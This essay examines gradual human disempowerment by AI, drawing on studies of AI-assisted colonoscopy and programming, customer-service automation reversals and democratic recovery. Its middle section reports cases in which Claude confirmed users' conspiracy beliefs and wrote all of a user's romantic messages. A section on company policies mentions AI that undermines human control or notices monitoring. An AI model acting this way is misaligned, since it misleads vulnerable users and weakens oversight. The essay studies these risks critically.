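If influence has a tipping point, the theory of temporary crossing suggests that a society might survive a short time beyond it, as the Greenland ice sheet might survive a few decades above its own threshold. How long it could survive would depend on how quickly institutions change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights within a few years, which suggests that political influence responds quickly, more like a coral reef than an ice sheet. Habits and professional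 traditions may last longer.

However, people who had lost influence over AI would find it harder to decide when to return to the safe side of the line. It may be safe to pass a tipping point for a limited time, but nobody should plan to do so.

Influence could also decline steeply without any tipping point. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this for AI risk in general with an S-shaped curve, on which risk rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, with no jump. If influence declined along a similar curve, a steep fall would be alarming, but undoing its causes would reverse it.

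A point of no return is nearly useless as a target, because nobody can overshoot it and come back. It is also very hard to recognise. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Proving it impossible would require explaining why every realistic route back had closed.

People living through such a loss would therefore not know whether they had passed the point of no return. Further effort after that point would be wasted, but giving up before it could make the loss permanent. The second mistake is so much worse that they should keep trying in almost any state of uncertainty. The same reasoning supports setting an agreed danger line well before the earliest plausible point of no return, to leave time to react.

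### When handing over a decision is a benefit

On a climate damage curve, each extra tenth of a degree does more harm than the one before. Losing influence is not always harmful, because people often gain by giving some of it up. A patient who lets a doctor choose a drug has less say over the treatment but is usually better off. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at several levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, a farmer who no longer steers the tractor can still decide what to grow.

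The philosopher Nyholm objects to treating all control as good. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery. When a group loses influence, it matters who the group is and what it used its influence for.

A simple curve with a peak describes the situation better than one that only gets worse. Let x be the share of decisions that a society hands to AI:

net benefit = bx − ax²

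The first term is the gain from faster and cheaper decisions, and the second is the harm from lost influence. Each further step is worth about b − 2ax, which is positive until x = b/2a and negative after that. If *a* and *b* are both 1, people gain by delegating up to half of their decisions and lose by going further. So the view that every increment does harm holds only beyond x = b/2a.

The numbers are again invented, and the curve is based on the assumption that a society could stop at the top, which may be the hardest part. A company that automates a decision keeps most of the gain, while everyone shares the loss of influence, so it will keep automating decisions after the total effect has turned negative. Students in the climate experiments bought too few chips for much the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that each transfer of a decision can be reasonable even though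 the transfers together weaken the institutions people could use to change course.

A better rule might be to count only the steps that are hard to reverse. If a city lets AI plan bus routes but can dismiss the system next year, people lose little influence. They lose much more if AI manages the process for deciding which systems to dismiss, even if that change affects fewer decisions.

### Growing richer while deciding less

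The strongest reason to doubt that a falling share of influence is a catastrophe is that people could live very well despite it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that quality of life might not drop below today's level. In their milder scenario, AI produces and consumes most of what the economy makes, but people still benefit from growth by owning shares or receiving payments from the state. Crime falls, public services improve and human art flourishes.

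They still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources. Whether it ranks with extinction is a question of values, as Sienicki and Sienicki openly say, since somebody has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A person who mainly wants health, company and security might reasonably accept the bargain.

The practical objection to that bargain is that people could not enforce it. Their comfort would last only as long as those in charge of the AI systems, or the systems themselves, kept providing it. Property might not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' descendants did not starve, but their economy still needed people. Relative loss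 is therefore harmless only if it never becomes absolute, and people who wrongly assumed it never would be in a poor position to correct the mistake.

### No thermometer for influence

Unlike temperature, human influence has no agreed scale. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful influence, but they say the scale is uncalibrated, so nobody could use it to tell whether a country stood at 0.6 or 0.7.

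The measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest each cover one part of society.

| Area | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national output | Output may rise while people keep the important decisions |
| Business | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A manager may approve AI advice without reading it |
| Culture | Share of widely viewed content made by AI | A person may have directed the AI closely |
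| Law | Complexity of legislation | Laws were hard to read long before AI |

The suggestions in the middle column come from Kulveit and colleagues, who acknowledge that distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them is an unsolved problem. The weaknesses in the last column would make an increase in any one measure hard to interpret.

Combining the measures would be harder still. If people's share of income fell by ten points while turnout at elections rose by ten, whoever built the index would have to decide how much voting is worth in wages. The index would also hide differences between people, because the owners of an AI company could gain the influence that everyone else was losing. Chin and colleagues similarly describe control as relative to who holds it. Danger lines for single measures, such as the labour share, are possible now, but until people settle such questions,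 a line for influence in general cannot have a budget like the 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that remain before 1.5°C.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment directly, looks at individual users. It examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

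The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user. The AI could leave the person with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A smaller model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

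The researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterwards. They also counted conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had written. The last column applies their rates to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| What the researchers found | Share of conversations | Per 100 million |
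|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were conspiring against them, or wrote all of a user's romantic messages, which the user sent unchanged. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

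In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of favourable ratings than average. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, presumably because the user did not know the beliefs were false. Those in which users had acted against their values were rated below average, since many of these users said they regretted it. These ratings modestly support the idea that people can give up influence willingly, without any scheme by AI.

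The rated sample also shows an increase over the year to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the rise, which roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. The increase is a reason to repeat the study, but it does not yet establish a trend in society.

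The researchers studied conversations without following users over time, so they could not see whether a user recovered the next day or grew more dependent over months. They probably missed many harms, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Users of other companies' assistants may also behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues measured what they call situational disempowerment, which is different from losing influence over society. They describe the structural kind as more permanent and pervasive. An accountant who loses her job to AI, understands exactly why and spends her days as she wishes would not count as disempowered in their study. If the same happened to every accountant, it would matter a great deal to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. A minister who believes an AI system's flattery is disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense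 while keeping all the powers of office.

The researchers suggest that the two kinds are connected. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if the AI shapes the results in ways its users do not intend, important work could drift away from human values. For now, the low rate in conversations about software gives little support to this, but that rate may understate the problem, because a programmer who accepts everything an AI system writes seldom discusses values with it.

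### Company limits on what AI can do

AI companies have also set danger lines, but for a different danger. Chin and colleagues summarise several of their safety policies. Meta looks for abilities that would make a system hard to oversee, such as doing AI research on its own or noticing when people are monitoring it. Google DeepMind's policy covers models that could undermine human control, xAI measures tendencies such as deception, and the South Korean company NAVER reviews its systems whenever their performance improves greatly.

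These policies deal with what an individual AI system can do or tends to do. None of the measures that Chin and colleagues describe would limit how many jobs AI takes, how many laws it drafts or how much influence citizens lose. A company could follow its policy fully while its customers replaced their staff with well-behaved systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect this difficulty, because in their scenario each AI system may do what its users ask while society moves away from what people want. A limit on disempowerment would have to apply to the customers and governments that use AI, as well as to the companies that build it.

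### Whether people would put up with it

Critics have asked why people would let any of this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster with little organised opposition. As evidence that people would resist, he cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who did the same in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens today are often highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did.

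Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese government controls both its companies and public debate more tightly. He expects countries to follow different paths, and some could reverse course. In the calculation above, he would be arguing that *a* is negative in many places.

Jedlička's criticism is a convincing objection to the idea of a smooth and uniform decline, but it does less to show that resistance would succeed. He notes himself that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes also work by withholding labour that an employer needs. Writers could stop film production in 2023 because studios could not make films without them, but the same strike would achieve little against a studio that had replaced its writers. Protest faces a similar problem if the police are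 automated. Resistance would therefore tend to be strongest while people still have much of their influence, which again favours an early danger line over a late one.

Differences between countries may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which restrain AI will fall behind economically and militarily, leaving the most powerful states with the most disempowered populations. Jedlička's examples show that countries start from different positions, but leave open whether competition would let them stay there. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that people could still lose control permanently.

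Jedlička's most useful point for a danger line is that people respond to what they believe is happening, so a prediction can help make itself true or false. A bank can collapse because its customers think it will. If people believe they are about to lose control to AI, they may react strongly enough to prevent it, and a publicly known danger line could help them react together. But if they believe they have already passed a point of no return, they may stop resisting and make the belief come true. Anyone who announces that a danger line has been crossed would need to explain at the same time that it was an agreed limit and that people can still go back.

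## Taking work back from AI: endoscopists, programmers and customer service

To return to the safe side of a danger line, people would have to take back work or decisions they had handed to AI, which they can do only if someone still knows how. No one has observed a whole society trying this, but researchers have studied doctors and programmers who worked with AI and then without it, and two large companies have backed away from replacing their customer service staff with AI.

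### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

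*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial in which the system automatically switched on for some days and off for others. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

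| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less attentive without them, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on.

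However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The detection rate also fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, which would happen if those high rates were partly luck. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone.

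The last row of the table can support either reading. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points, so if doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without AI in those trials had already become less alert through using it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI. In a later reply to letters about the study, the researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

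### Whether the skill returns

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closest to testing recovery. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory result.

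| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears once the researchers allow for which doctors did the examinations, since some did very few after AI. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

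Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. That is plausible, but the trial did not measure how well the Norwegians worked without AI during the months they were using it, so their skill may have dipped and recovered, or never dipped at all. The trial was also too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

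A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it, and found that unassisted detection did not decline. Doctors with high detection rates at the start improved. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part and that the study was not randomised. The doctors kept practising without AI, which may be why they kept the skill.

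Two reviews from autumn 2026 leave open whether working with AI erodes doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the same doctors' unassisted work before, during and after a period with AI, and assign the order at random. Budzyń and colleagues have asked for such trials.

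### Programmers learning a new tool

The endoscopists already had their skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) described an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether people acquire a skill at all when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

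In its summary of the trial, Anthropic gives average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the task and had to work out how to fix them.

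The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked AI a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
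| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The other twelve averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers who had no AI. So the whole loss came from people who let the assistant do the thinking, and they saved little time.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked how the code works may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with tools that need less input.

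In the first of their pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. An employer who wants staff to practise without AI may need to do more than ask.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A doctor who has become less alert can probably recover with practice, but a programmer who never learned to find errors has to start from the beginning, with a teacher who did learn. A failure to learn is also harder to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI at work mostly capture skilled people applying what they already know. A company could see good work in such records without noticing that its beginners were not becoming experts. The paper does not conclude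 that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

Other evidence points in the same direction as Anthropic's trial. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, and they asked more often when help was cheap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of replacing practice with AI improved more slowly, except those linked to teams for two elite contests. Selection probably explains this exception, since those contests test people without AI, and someone who had let AI do the practising would not have qualified. Exams without AI might therefore help maintain a supply of skilled people, though they would not create skill by themselves.

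One junior developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) compared themselves with someone who learned without AI and said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced." Others among the 13 people interviewed set themselves rules, such as never using a function they did not understand.

Fewer beginners may also get the chance to learn on the job. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. AI is only one possible cause, since companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards.

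Invented numbers can illustrate why a shortage of experts would appear late. If careers last 30 years and the same number of people enter a profession every year, a 20% cut in intake shrinks the workforce by only about 7% after ten years, which hardly anyone would notice. If intake stops altogether, the workforce shrinks by a third in ten years. Employers could then start hiring again, but the new recruits would need another 20 years to gain 20 years' experience. An individual's alertness may change within months, but a profession's stock of experts, like an ice sheet rather than a reef, changes over decades.

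### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, was among the most vocal advocates of replacing staff with AI. It said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and later that it had hired nobody for a year. Fortune (May 2025) reported that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that automation "went too far" and had hurt service quality, according to McKay in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*.

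The change was smaller than the headlines suggested. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which staff worked from home at times they chose. Klarna hoped these staff would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it still used through outside contractors, so people had never stopped answering its customers. Mousicos (2025) reports in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* that Siemiatkowski also denied the company was turning away from AI.

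In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls. The staff's union called this an "outright lie". It said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted an "error" and withdrew the cuts, Information Age reported. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

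The bank continued to cut staff elsewhere after the reversal. In 2026 it announced that it would cut 176 technology and engineering jobs, nearly four times as many as it had restored, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. The bank denied that it was moving the work overseas. The union called the bank's latest redundancies "savage" in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). It is unclear how many of these jobs AI replaced. By November, politicians had summoned the heads of Australia's four biggest banks to two days of questions about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

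### What made it possible to go back

Both companies could still call on trained people. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, before its staff had moved to other jobs, and Klarna's contractors were still working. If either company had waited five years, it would have had to recruit and train people from scratch.

The AI had also done worse than the companies expected. Customers noticed poor answers, and bank staff could count the calls. A chief executive who brings people back for those reasons is correcting a business mistake and doesn't need any particular concern for human influence to do so.

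Going back to human workers was also cheap. Forty-five salaries are a trivial sum for a bank the size of Commonwealth Bank, and Klarna was partly replacing one group of paid agents with another. Even so, Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision only after a dispute with the union, without which managers might have gone on believing their own figures.

### When AI does the work better

If the voice bot had answered calls better than the staff did, Commonwealth Bank would have had no error to admit. Customers would have been content, and the union could not have defended the jobs by saying that service was suffering. Anyone who still wanted people to do the work would have had to argue for accepting worse service.

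If AI really adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate in colonoscopy, a hospital that gave it up would miss adenomas in about 80 more of every 1,000 patients. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose that doctors instead practise regularly with the AI switched off, in real examinations or simulations, and that hospitals track their results with and without it. If one real examination in ten were AI-free, the additional misses would fall to about 8 in every 1,000 patients. Those patients would still have adenomas missed in order to protect against a failure that may never happen. A hospital short of money, or competing with one that never switches its AI off, will be tempted to stop the AI-free practice.

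The supply of trained people would shrink more slowly, as experts lost practice or retired and fewer beginners replaced them. This makes taking work back from the AI harder every year, because the AI improves while the people who might replace it get worse. An easy reversal is therefore most likely early, when the AI still makes obvious mistakes and the case for keeping people is easiest to make.

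If AI does the work better, people may have no reason to take it back. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilot, and argue that doctors who no longer search every frame for polyps can attend to other things, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. This seems right for many tasks, and few people regret that clerks no longer do long division. The argument is weaker where people must check the AI's work, because a programmer who cannot find errors cannot tell whether the AI has made one.

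Whether AI does better can also depend on what people measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors there found more large adenomas in the examinations without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so those in the rooms without AI may have been sicker. But critics could raise the question only because half the rooms had no AI. A hospital that used AI everywhere would have no such comparison, which is a reason to keep some people working without it even where it seems clearly superior.

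Skill and employment are only parts of human influence. An endoscopist who regains a high detection rate gains no say in which AI the hospital buys, and the 45 bank workers kept their jobs without gaining a vote on the next round of cuts. People can also control work they cannot do themselves, as parliaments do when they regulate surgery. A government that still answered to its citizens could require hospitals and banks to keep training people, and could fund the training, even if AI did the work better. Under such a rule, taking work back from AI would not have to be profitable for each company, but citizens would still need the political power to demand the rule.

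## Countries that recovered democratic control, and whether AI would prevent it

Since 1900, dozens of countries have become less democratic and then recovered, which is the nearest thing to a historical record of people regaining lost political power. They recovered mostly through elections, courts and mass protest, and sometimes because soldiers refused to carry out an order. Advanced AI could weaken all of these if governments came to need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

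### How often countries have recovered

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries from 0 to 1 on how free their elections, media and associations are. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to identify every substantial decline since 1900. A decline starts when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts as substantial if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises clearly or stays still for five years. A recovery must also be substantial, and must begin within five years of the end of the decline.

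By this definition, countries reversed 98 of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022, or 48%. Another 40 declines were still under way, and if none of those countries recovers, the share falls to 40%. The version published in the journal *Democratization* (2025) adds a year of data and gives 52%, and 73% for the last 30 years. In 90% of the recoveries, democracy ended up roughly as strong as before, or stronger, so this was the outcome of about 47% of declines.

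"Regained" is used loosely here, because a country counts as restored if it finishes less than 0.10 below its starting point. A hypothetical country that fell from 0.58 to 0.40 and climbed back to 0.50 would qualify, despite recovering only a little over half of what it lost.

The five-year rule understates how often countries recover. Argentina's generals seized power in 1976 and left in 1983, but that return to democracy is not among the 98 recoveries because six years separated the decline from the improvement. Many long dictatorships eventually fell, so the share of countries that ever recover must be higher than the 52% that recovered soon after a decline.

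Some of the recoveries are also poor evidence of popular power. Several European countries regained democracy in the 1940s because foreign armies drove out the German occupiers. Other recoveries happened in countries that were not democracies before or after. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found that this was true of 36 of the 68 cases in which a country returned to about its earlier level of democracy.

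V-Dem's policy brief *U-Turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025) covers only the 99 declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, but 46% of the 99 declines ended in a recovery after the breakdown. In those recoveries, the decline was usually halted within about five years. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level when the decline had lasted more than ten years.

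That is the closest thing in the record to a point of no return, but it doesn't show that waiting caused the failure. Rulers who can weaken a democracy for ten years may have been stronger or more popular from the start.

### How long the recoveries have lasted

Bianchi and colleagues mainly object that recent recoveries rarely last. They checked whether countries that had returned to democracy kept their new level of democracy for at least five years. About 82% did before 1994, but only about one in ten has since then. (The article lists 21 recent recoveries, but its figure of 10.5% fits two out of 19.) The two that lasted were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

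They give three reasons. The first is that the old rulers leave behind loyal judges and officials, and laws that are hard to repeal. The second is that the new government often finds it convenient to keep the powers it inherited. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had jailed him. He began with reforms, but his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising. The third is that polarisation, foreign propaganda and public tolerance of strong rulers have all increased.

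Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, are almost as pessimistic. Of 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990, they found four that had recovered their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Six had started to recover and then slid again. Democracy was still eroding in nine.

The researchers disagree even about individual countries. Sri Lanka is Somer and McCoy's one lasting success, but Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of failure, because the reforms that followed the 2015 election stalled and the old ruling family returned to the presidency in 2019. A country can evidently try again after a failed recovery, since mass protests drove Sri Lanka's president out in 2022 and, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the country had the highest score in its history by 2025.

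Roughly half of democratic declines reverse fairly soon, but most recent recoveries have been unstable. These findings are compatible because a country that repeatedly loses and regains democracy is counted as a new recovery each time. Argentina accounted for five recoveries between 1930 and 1974.

### Poland after 2023

Poland shows what recovery involves in practice. The dispute began in October 2015, when the outgoing parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, the 15-member court that can strike down laws. Two of those seats were not yet due to be filled. The nationalist Law and Justice party (PiS), which had just won the election, rejected all five judges and elected five of its own, and a president allied with the party swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original appointments were lawful, but PiS ignored the ruling (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake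 in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*).

In early 2016 the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments, and by the end of the year the government had a sympathetic judge, Julia Przyłębska, in charge of it. The government also gave a minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public television and radio, and dozens of journalists and managers lost their jobs or resigned.

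Poles protested against the government, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Tribunal, with the disputed judges on it, was not a court established by law. PiS had captured much of the state but still depended on European Union money. The EU fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying a court order and froze development funds, according to Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

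Poland's election of October 2023 was decisive. Turnout passed 74%, the highest since the end of communism, and three opposition groups led by Donald Tusk won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. The new government tried to undo the capture of the courts. Parliament passed a resolution declaring three of the 2015 appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal flawed, and the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, drafted laws to make appointments less political and bar politicians from the Tribunal for some years after they leave office.

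However, the president could veto those laws, and Tusk's coalition was 28 seats short of the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto if every member voted. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, blocked the reforms. Karol Nawrocki, also backed by PiS, won the presidency in 2025, which left the coalition without a way to enact the reforms through ordinary legislation.

The dispute has since become physical. *Poland's Constitutional Civil War* (Sierakowski, 2026), a column fiercely critical of the president, describes footage of Nawrocki and his allies forcing their way into the Tribunal at night and shoving judges aside. Nawrocki has also used the swearing-in ceremony to obstruct judges whom parliament elected. *Poland's president vetoes government bill* (Notes From Poland, 2026) reports that on 1 December he vetoed a bill to settle the status of judges appointed under the contested PiS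 system.

Each side accuses the other of breaking the law. Szczerbiak fears that Poland could end up with two rival legal systems, in which people recognise a judge's authority according to which party they support. Bianchi and colleagues identify an awkward choice that even the government's defenders face. If reformers follow every rule, the old rulers' appointees can obstruct them for years, but breaking rules to go faster weakens the respect for law that reformers are trying to restore. Tusk's government was accused of breaking the law within days of taking office, when it replaced the managers of public broadcasters without going through the media council that PiS had set up.

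V-Dem's score for Poland has risen by 0.23 since 2022, one of the largest gains among the ten recoveries under way in 2025, but it remains below its 2015 level. Somer and McCoy count the country as fully recovered. V-Dem's assessment fits better with the continuing dispute over the top court's membership, although voters have regained their most important power, to dismiss a government.

### Five levers of popular power

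Poland's recovery depended mainly on votes, with help from courts and outside money. South Korea's shows how soldiers can also help by limiting their use of force. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and citizens obstructed them, and the troops did not use enough force to clear the building. Within about three hours, 190 members had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025 and in its ruling credited both the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Voters elected a new president in June.

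The table lists five levers that people have used, why each works, and how AI might weaken it. Most of the last column follows the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

| Lever | Example | Why it works | How AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Poland, 2023 | Losing rulers must leave or openly cheat | AI writes and carries out policy, whoever wins |
| Courts | South Korea, 2025 | Officials obey the judges | Law becomes too complex for people to use |
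| Strikes | Poland's shipyards, 1980 | The state needs the work done | AI does the work |
| Taxes | English kings and Parliament | Rulers need people's money | AI profits supply the money |
| Soldiers and police | South Korea, 2024 | Force needs people to apply it | Machines apply it |

The levers also support one another. A president who loses an election or a court case could stay in office if enough soldiers and officials agreed to help. Votes and rulings therefore work partly because a ruler cannot govern alone. Kulveit and colleagues note that even collecting taxes requires most people to comply voluntarily, and that a totalitarian state still needs people to staff its security forces.

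### Would AI really weaken them?

The argument is strongest for soldiers and police. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the major nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns did far better when members of the security forces changed sides. Automated forces would not change sides to protect relatives in the crowd. AI surveillance might also let a government identify organisers and break up a protest before it grew, so fewer officers would have to decide whether to change sides.

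Strikes would lose their force as AI took over the strikers' work, though they would stay effective much longer in jobs that are hard to automate.

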